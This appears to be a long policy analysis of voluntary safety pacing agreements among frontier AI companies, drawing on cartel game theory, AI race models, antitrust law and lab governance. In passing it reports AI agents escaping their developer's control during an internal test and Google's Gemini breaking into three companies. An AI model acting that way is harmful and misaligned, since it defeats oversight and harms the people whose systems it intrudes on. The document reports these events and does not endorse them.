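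Pledges can also delay laws. The administration has presented the accord as its answer to calls for regulation, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the approach as a turn away from the government reviews that Trump had ordered in June. Those reviews, which are also voluntary, let officials examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before launch, according to Fortune. The administration finished the detailed framework for them in August but did not release it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology, Fortune reported. Officials may have had security reasons for withholding the framework, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed it without being able to read it.

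Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they have been met, fit each company's business and require companies to report publicly on what they have done. The accord does poorly on all three. It leaves "robust" undefined and sets the same terms for Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, as for OpenAI. The roadmap due on December 31 is the only item the companies have explicitly agreed to announce. They could make the rest much easier to judge by naming their auditors, publishing the auditors' instructions and setting a date for the first findings.

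## When can a few rival companies hold to a safety agreement that nobody enforces?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals might carry on without it. An agreement among the leading companies would address that concern if they kept it. Suppose they all agreed not to let a new model work on its successor until people had studied it for two months, with no regulator to check compliance and no court to punish cheating. The only deterrent would be the risk that the other companies would find out and go back to racing.

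Cartels have the same problem. Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high cannot sue a member that undercuts them, yet some cartels have lasted for years. Economists explain this by treating the agreement as a game that the companies play again every month, so each weighs today's gain from cheating against what it would lose later.

### How long can a cheat stay hidden?

Suppose each company earns *c* a month while everyone keeps to the agreement. A company that cheats earns more, *d* a month, for the *T* months before the others notice. After that, the agreement collapses, everyone races, and each company earns only *p* a month. Let δ be the weight a company puts on next month's profit compared with this month's. If δ is 0.95, a dollar next month counts for 95 cents now.

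Keeping the agreement for good is worth

c/(1 − δ).

Cheating brings *T* months of secret gains followed by endless racing, which together are worth

d(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) + δ^T × p/(1 − δ).

A company does better by keeping its word if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ^T ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

With *c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *p* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. At δ = 0.95, the left-hand side is 0.51 after 13 months and 0.49 after 14, so the agreement survives if the other companies notice a breach within 13 months. In the table, one or two of these invented figures change at a time.

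| Case | Condition | Longest delay in detection that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.95^T ≥ 0.5 | 13 months |
| The race may soon be decided (δ = 0.8) | 0.8^T ≥ 0.5 | 3 months |
| Cheating pays more (*d* = 11) | 0.95^T ≥ 0.8 | 4 months |
| Both at once | 0.8^T ≥ 0.8 | 1 month |

A company's δ would fall from 0.95 to 0.8, even if its managers were as patient as before, if it thought there was a 16% chance each month that someone would win the race for good and make the agreement irrelevant. Some people in the industry expect a turning point soon. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

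As with a speed limit between states, the expectation that makes a safety agreement between the companies seem urgent also makes it harder to keep, because it lowers δ and raises *d*.

### What cartels teach

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler argued that a cartel's main difficulty is detecting secret price cuts. Members rarely see each other's discounts, so they have to infer them from unexplained losses of customers. The more sellers there are, the harder it is to tell cheating from bad luck. Stigler thought publicly opened bids, such as those for many government contracts, were ideal for a cartel because every member could see at once who had undercut the agreed price.

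An AI company can secretly break a safety agreement by hiding a training run, much as a company can secretly break a price-fixing agreement by offering hidden discounts. Rivals can look for hints in chip orders, hiring and what staff say after changing employers. Otherwise, they may not learn of the run until the company releases the model months later.

Edward Green and Robert Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) describes a further problem, which is that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival has cheated. In their model, each company sees only the market price, which drops if a member overproduces but also if demand is weak. The members treat any price below a set level as a sign of cheating, compete fiercely for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still break out whenever demand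 is weak enough. If the members didn't fight them, cheating would be profitable.

For AI companies, the ambiguous signal would be a rival's sudden leap in capability, which might come from a forbidden training run or from a clever idea. If the others treated every leap as a breach, the agreement would keep collapsing even when no one had cheated, and each collapse would bring the reckless racing the agreement was meant to prevent. If they ignored leaps, a company could cheat without being punished.

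Short punishments, like those in Green and Porter's model, limit the damage from a false alarm but deter less. In the starting case above, suppose the companies race for one year after detecting a breach and then return to restraint. The agreement then holds only if breaches are detected within 7 months, down from 13.

**More companies** make an agreement harder to sustain. If four companies share the same total profit as in the starting case, each earns 1.5 under restraint and 0.5 in a race. If a cheat still earns 5, the longest tolerable delay falls to 4 months. A safety agreement also needs every member to comply, because one careless developer can endanger everybody. If each of five developers is 90% likely to comply, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five comply is 59%.

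**Companies outside the agreement** make restraint less valuable to its members. If an outsider takes enough customers to cut *c* from 3 to 2, the members can tolerate a detection delay of 5 months. If it cuts *c* to 1, they earn no more by holding back than by racing, and any delay in detection makes the agreement fail. Chinese developers are the obvious outsiders to an American agreement. Amodei puts American companies at most six to twelve months ahead of them, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so a long halt at a fixed level would let the Chinese developers catch up.

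**Open-weight rivals** publish their models for anyone to download and run. The members cannot punish the users of such a model, and its developer cannot recall it. But these rivals also limit what a member can gain by cheating, because customers will not pay much for a better model if a free one will soon match it. If open-weight rivals cut *c* to 2 and *d* to 3, the longest delay is 13 months again. Whether open models destabilise an agreement therefore depends on whether they reduce the profits from restraint more than the gains from cheating. People mainly worried about misuse would still worry about open models, whether or not there was an agreement.

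### If a disaster would ruin everyone

Besides fearing retaliation, a company might hold back because a disaster would destroy its own business. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when that motive would be enough to restrain two companies that care only about profit.

In the model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to top speed. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both companies' profits for good, and the risk can grow with the size of the lead. Until a disaster happens, a company earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

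The two do better by pacing together than by racing together if the yearly risk from racing is at least

(1 − g) × m,

where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of top development speed and *m* is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If profits would grow at 20% a year and safety research moves at half speed, the threshold is 10% a year. Companies of this kind would knowingly run almost a one-in-ten risk of disaster every year before they preferred to slow down. The model counts only their lost profits, and a company that also cared about the public would slow down sooner.

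Companies may race even when they would all prefer joint restraint. At low risk they race. In a middle range they may do either, because each will hold back if it expects the others to and race otherwise. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high. Patience and faster safety research both favour restraint, but even safety research that almost kept up with development would not rule racing out. Public statements like the ones the chief executives made in September have some value, because in the middle range a credible announcement could change what each company expects of the others.

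Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. In another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. The longer deployment takes, the larger the lead a company can build by cheating before its rival can respond.

Unlike the companies in these models, real companies disagree about how dangerous racing is. A company that puts the risk at 1% a year has different incentives from one that puts it at 20%, and it will race whatever the other announces.

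### Can rivals know too much about each other?

Everything above suggests that companies should watch each other closely, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a simple model of a one-time race.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

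The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for three settings.

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk is lowest in every row when companies know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. But companies know roughly how good their own models are, so the last two columns matter more. Openness raises the risk between bitter enemies, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When enmity is lower and capability counts for less, openness can reduce the risk, because the second-placed team can see that catching up isn't worth the danger. Adding teams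 raises the risk in most settings, while reducing enmity always lowers it.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the best score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the race happens only once. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the first assumption in their study of races between states and found that openness usually helps unless tiny leads decide the outcome. More importantly for companies, the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no agreement to keep, so information can't help them catch a rival breaking one. As with states, a neutral monitor could also limit its reports to whether each company was within the limits.

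On November 22, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). He wants them to commit to a common limit and not cross it until they have better ways to monitor what their models do. OpenAI has published its own figures, though Pachocki accepted that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* lists them on a logarithmic scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematics problems. OpenAI expects another set of transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7.

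A shared measure that worked would shorten the detection delay. But OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, which rivals cannot use to test their models unless OpenAI shares it. Pachocki also acknowledged that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could respect the limit and still gain an advantage over its rivals. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, according to Diario TI, but nobody has reported that another developer agreed to the limit.

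### What the companies did in 2026

Several companies slowed down in 2026 without any agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that after the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the training in which models learn by trial and reward, and stopped work on its next model, Astra. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. On September 28 it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

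OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, describes the September pause as having come "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. OpenAI also complains that it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which is an example of the detection problem.

Anthropic announced its own delay the same day. It had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has moved dozens of staff to security, alignment and monitoring, is moving well over 100 in all, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems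 in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

The company's 14-day wait does not apply to safety work, and Amodei admits it is far shorter than the wait he wants the law to require.

Google kept releasing models, with four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and November 18. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, compares Google's conduct with Anthropic's to suggest that only Anthropic is slowing down.

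The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Google had not promised to slow down, so it did not defect from anything. A release also shows only that a company finished training a model some time ago. Anthropic delayed training its next model, and a release doesn't show how fast Google is training its own. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader waits. Google could claim to be the company that is behind, though less easily after it announced that its newest model ranked first on an index of coding agents. Its behavior once it has caught up will be better evidence.

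The pauses show that a leading company will sometimes give up several weeks on its own. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But both companies had other reasons to stop. OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and faced lawsuits, and Anthropic needed to secure its systems against theft. A company gives up less by pausing to repair its own defences than by pausing only for the public's benefit. The pauses also did not test an agreement, because no company had made its pause depend on what another did.

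The events of 2026 give a rough idea of how long a secret can last. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. But Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this only on September 18, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. A four-month delay would be harmless in the starting case above, but too long if the race may soon be decided. A forbidden training run has no outside victim to report it, so it could easily stay hidden for longer.

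### A race to the top

Amodei believes competition can also push companies towards safety. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company adopts a responsible practice, and others copy it because they want the same staff, customers and press coverage. For example, when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

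In the repeated game, a good reputation raises the payoff from restraint. If it adds 1 to *c* in the starting case, the agreement survives a detection delay of 27 months. But a company that cheats in secret keeps its good reputation until someone finds out, so *d* also rises by 1, and the agreement then survives a delay of only 17 months. Reputation still helps, but it works best for things a job candidate can see, such as a published framework, rather than things they can't, such as the number of agents a company runs on research overnight.

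*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) reaches a similar result for customers. It models a market in which some journalists pay to investigate AI products and others report at random. Good reporting can lead users to choose safe products and developers to make them. Reporting fails to do this when investigation or safety costs too much, reports are too unreliable, or most developers are careless to begin with. Success also weakens the incentive for safety, because once nearly all products are safe, users stop checking and adopt everything.

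Companies also face the opposite pressure, a race to the bottom in which each cuts its precautions a little because the others have. Amodei accepts that this is "very real". He also admits a tension in his own strategy, since a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into both a race to the top and a faster race to superintelligence. If the "top" is still well short of safe, he argues, the first race does not justify the second. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can also drive the race to the top from second place.

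Neither of them can show what would have happened without Anthropic. Other companies copied its safety framework, but several of them, and Anthropic itself, also weakened their promises to stop. The race to the top seems to have spread practices that require little sacrifice and help with recruitment. It has done much less to encourage restraint, which a pacing agreement would need.

Amodei himself does not think voluntary action is enough, and wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines. This follows from the arithmetic above. If one company in five can cause the disaster alone, a custom that the other four follow may be almost worthless, though it would be a great improvement in most industries.

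### What rivals may lawfully agree

American antitrust law makes a private pacing agreement harder still. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification. They judge most other collaborations by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

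An agreement to slow development could count as a limit on output. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, who advise companies on this risk, think the agreement's wording and structure would matter a great deal. A promise to develop more slowly together looks much worse to a court than a joint investment in safety research after which each company sets its own timetable.

A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices led to unsafe buildings. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that the Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law. A pacing agreement might fare better, because a limit on training would not directly restrict price competition as the engineers' ban did, but no company would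 want to be the one to test this in court.

Much other cooperation carries little risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* draws the line mainly between technical information and business plans.

| What rivals might do | Likely position in American law |
|---|---|
| Pause alone, or publish their own limits | Lawful, since there is no agreement |
| Exchange incident reports, security flaws and defences | Low risk if they leave out prices, customers and strategy |
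| Test each other's models or do safety research together | Usually lawful, under the rule of reason |
| Write common safety standards | Depends on the content and on whether the standards shut others out |
| Share release dates, training budgets or the abilities of unreleased models | Risky |
| Agree to slow training or delay releases | Possibly illegal whatever the motive |
| Ask Congress together for a law that slows all of them | Protected, because companies may lobby jointly |

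OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share safety information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust cases can deter useful cooperation even when the fear has little basis. He wants legal safe harbours for this kind of cooperation.

That fear has grown since December 2024, when the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies had promised in those guidelines not to challenge most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. That promise would hardly have protected the leading AI companies, which together hold far more. In February 2026 the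 agencies asked for comments on a replacement, but had not issued one by July.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Companies later approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Much of the disagreement comes from people confusing the two requests.

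Officials of both parties are sceptical of an antitrust exemption for safety work. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect incumbents. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held the same job under Biden, argued that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

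Outside specialists mostly agree with the officials. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether competitors that slow down for safety need special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if agencies could excuse harm to competition on safety grounds, they would soon have to consider every other social goal too. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Miller likewise sees more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

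For incident reports, joint tests and shared defences, the sceptics have the better case. In 2014 the agencies issued a policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, and a similar one for AI could settle most doubts. A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan. But either kind of guidance binds only the agencies, so a customer or a state attorney general could still sue.

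The sceptics' argument does not cover an agreement to slow down. "Legitimate collaboration" is lawful almost by definition, but it is unclear whether a joint slowdown would count as legitimate. A company that wanted one would need an exemption or, better, a law that set the limit, because companies can obey a law without having to agree with each other.

Antitrust law also makes a private agreement harder to sustain. Rivals could detect violations quickly only by telling each other about training runs and unreleased models, which lawyers advise them not to do. The Justice Department even rewards defection, since the first member to confess to a criminal cartel can escape prosecution. The law is designed to make secret agreements between competitors unstable, and it would also destabilize an agreement that improved safety.

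### Is pacing a cartel?

The American Conservative makes the most detailed case that a safety agreement would serve the companies' own interests. Frontier developers spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and several lose money. An agreement to go slower would let them cut that spending without fear that a rival would overtake them. The magazine also cites American railways, which once pressed for freight rates to be published so that no member of their cartel could offer secret discounts. It argues that opening every company's books to safety evaluators would likewise make it harder to break the agreement in secret.

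The comparison with railways is a good one, and Stigler would have recognised it. An agreement is more stable when it has few members, who can inspect each other's records and quickly punish violations, whether its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe or to overcharge customers. Both kinds of agreement can involve close monitoring, so the more important differences are what the companies have agreed to limit, who sets the limit and who sees the information. A rule against using unstudied models to build their successors leaves companies free to compete on price and service. If an independent agency sets the rule and the evaluators report to that agency, the companies learn little that would help them fix prices.

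Whether the leading companies would want a limit also depends on its form. A cap on the rate of progress tends to preserve their advantage, because everyone moves forward at the same speed. They would have little reason to want a fixed ceiling, because it would let smaller companies catch up, and China too. Amodei's latest proposals contain some of each. The waiting period limits the rate of progress, and the capability thresholds are ceilings that companies could not pass until their safety had improved to match.

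A related charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that laws aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let incumbents write the rules and then keep others out. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues that technical standards carry the same risk, because a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitor's model can pass it.

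Amodei replies that the laws he supports exempt small companies, and cites the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that the threshold spares them the burden. They may be right that customers and investors will come to expect the same paperwork from everyone. But the heaviest duties in those laws do not apply to them, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to write a safety report. The exemption helps less if a company is a well-funded challenger about to pass the threshold.

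Some people who want strict regulation are suspicious of Anthropic for the opposite reason. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, called Amodei's November essay very good but said the company should be judged by its actions. He noted that its lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that Amodei's own plan could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because nobody can yet reliably judge what a model will be able to do.

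If Anthropic wanted a cartel, as one group of critics claims, it should be lobbying for demanding rules that newcomers could not meet. The October draft was weak by Bullock's account, which better fits the other group's view that the company wants to avoid constraints. Neither view explains the six-week delay very well, though the delay was a far smaller sacrifice than a binding limit would be. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes, and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities, and the new Congress meets in January.

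## Do investors weaken or strengthen a company's safety promises?

Investors pressed OpenAI hard over who should control it in 2023 and again in 2025, and both times got much of what they wanted. There is less evidence that shareholders have made any frontier developer more careful. A company listed on a stock market has duties to disclose risks and faces heavy liability for false statements, but Anthropic listed only in November 2026, and no court has yet applied those duties to its safety promises.

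### Paying for computing power

Developers need outside money mainly for chips. By October 2026 Anthropic had committed to spending roughly $500 billion on computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). That includes $114.5 billion for Google and $120.5 billion for a SpaceX subsidiary, so nearly half the money goes to two companies with their own frontier models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total nearer $800 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel several of the contracts, and some run for ten years.

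$500 billion spread evenly over ten years is $50 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September was $35 billion, but it was growing fast, with $16.8 billion coming in the third quarter. The company also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and raised another $81 billion by going public. It can easily afford a six-week delay. A pause of several years would be much harder, because the company would still have bills to pay while customers, many of whom have no long-term contract, moved to newer models.

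This pressure would exist even if no investor complained. However, it is inferred from the accounts, which show what a pause might cost Anthropic but not whether that cost has ever changed a safety decision.

### What Anthropic's trust can and cannot do

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors must serve the long-run interests of shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made honestly and on good information, so even these directors could delay a model's release for six months to avoid lawsuits or a ruined reputation.

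Being a public benefit corporation matters in harder cases, such as a pause that clearly costs shareholders money. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a benefit corporation could also have considered the public's interest.

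However, directors need not give that interest much weight. Under Delaware law, they must balance profit, the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, but the law protects almost any informed, disinterested decision about how to do so. Members of the public cannot sue over that decision. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form makes directors accountable only to shareholders, which is why the company added a trust.

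The trust is meant to have five members with no financial stake in the company. It holds a single share whose only use is to elect and remove certain directors. When lawyers described the design in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number of those directors was to grow over time. Many reports now say that the trust controls a majority of the board, but La Nación's account of the seven seats shows that its control is weaker than that:

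- The trust alone elects three directors.
- Shareholders elect three more, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

Suppose the trustees wanted a year's delay and the founders did not. The trustees could fill three seats with people who agreed with them, but they would still need a fourth vote. They cannot order the delay themselves, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that they cannot dismiss Amodei directly either. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

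Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on special matters through a class of shares, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. The new structure gives outside investors much less power to overrule or abolish the trust, but leaves it dependent on the founders.

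Anthropic's promises therefore depend more on its founders than on its new shareholders. The founders keep their 50.1% even if they sell shares, until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. But they are investors too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, including options and shares he votes for others, which were worth about $20 billion at the $83 offer price. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal gain from a high share price, but a founder may still be tempted by a higher price because it would leave more money to give away.

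### OpenAI's investors and its foundation

OpenAI's first design looked stronger on paper because a nonprofit board controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held equity campaigned for his return, and that he was back within five days. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

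The campaign and its result are well documented, but the claim that investors overruled a decision about safety is an inference. The board had accused Altman of not being consistently candid, and Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days before Altman returned, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. The employees had a financial motive, since they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, but many also simply wanted Altman back.

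OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who followed, and nearly all the staff threatened to go. This is a problem for every design that relies on an independent board, because a board has little power to enforce its decisions when the company's main asset is its staff and they can leave together. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat if they removed directors whom the staff supported.

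In 2025 investors put their demands on OpenAI into a contract. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a funding round of up to $40 billion and disclosed that the round could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Investors wanted ordinary shares instead of stakes with capped returns. OpenAI's original plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control, but the company dropped that part in May after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have opposed the restructuring.

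When OpenAI restructured that October, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general also set conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
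- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

The first condition is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who may weigh safety against profit. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely be supervising themselves. The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but its power over internal tests is less clear, and OpenAI lost control of its agents during an internal test in July 2026.

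In Shontell (2026), *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, calling September "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety. According to Exame's *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"* (2026), he said OpenAI had put up with a very complex structure partly for times like this, because it must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

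If Altman meant this, he thinks a listing would make restraint harder, and he knows more about OpenAI's investors than almost anyone. But he also had commercial reasons to wait. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June. According to Exame, the New York Times reported that same month that the company was leaning towards 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had risen after its listing and then plunged. Altman gave safety as the reason three months later, so safety may have confirmed a decision that OpenAI had already partly made.

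### Companies that answer to a founder

Meta, Google and SpaceX have no equivalent of the trust or the Foundation. Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure before Google turned them down in 2021. Musk's AI company began as a public benefit corporation, gave up that status in 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX, which he controls.

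| Company | Who can remove directors | Who could force or veto a delay | Who could sue the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust for three seats; the founders' majority for three; the trust and nominating committee together for one | Management, or any four of the seven directors | Shareholders with $2 million of stock, over the balance between profit and public benefit |
| OpenAI | The Foundation | Management or the company's board; the Foundation's safety committee can stop a release | Investors with 2% of the shares; attorneys general can enforce their conditions |
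| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, at Alphabet | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Meta's shareholders |
| SpaceXAI | Musk, at SpaceX | Musk | SpaceX's shareholders, perhaps only those with a large stake |

The $2 million figure comes from Delaware law, under which shareholders can sue a benefit corporation over how it balances profit and public benefit only if they own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of stock when that is less. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 2% is $30 billion, so listing gave thousands of Anthropic's shareholders a right that only a few very large ones had before. They could sue over too little safety or too much, but would probably lose either way because courts defer to directors. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies set a minimum stake of up to 3% for such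 suits.

Founder control removes investor pressure for more caution as well as for less. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. It had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. These shareholders wanted more caution, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to defeat any proposal they made.

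### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's October IPO filing spent 93 of its 335 pages on risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

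Anthropic told investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even when this reduced the value of their shares in the near term. This warning makes restraint easier, because an investor who bought shares after reading it can hardly accuse the company of bad faith for delaying training. But Anthropic also wrote that it could not assure investors it would achieve its purpose, so they would find it just as hard to sue if the company put profit first.

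The filing gave no figure for spending on safety. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, an earlier draft called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said it competed with computing power and talent for limited funds. Anthropic had said that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. If the company published that share every quarter, investors could press it to raise or lower the number.

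Mowshowitz thinks the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, the company would limit the pace of development only if the whole industry did, and expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. Eleven days after listing, Anthropic announced a training delay, which suggests it was willing to do slightly more on its own than he had concluded.

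### Liability for false statements

A company that sells shares to the public is liable if its registration statement, the filing behind the sale, contains a materially false statement or omits a required material fact. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the difference between the offer price and the shares' value when they sue, unless the company shows that something else caused the fall.

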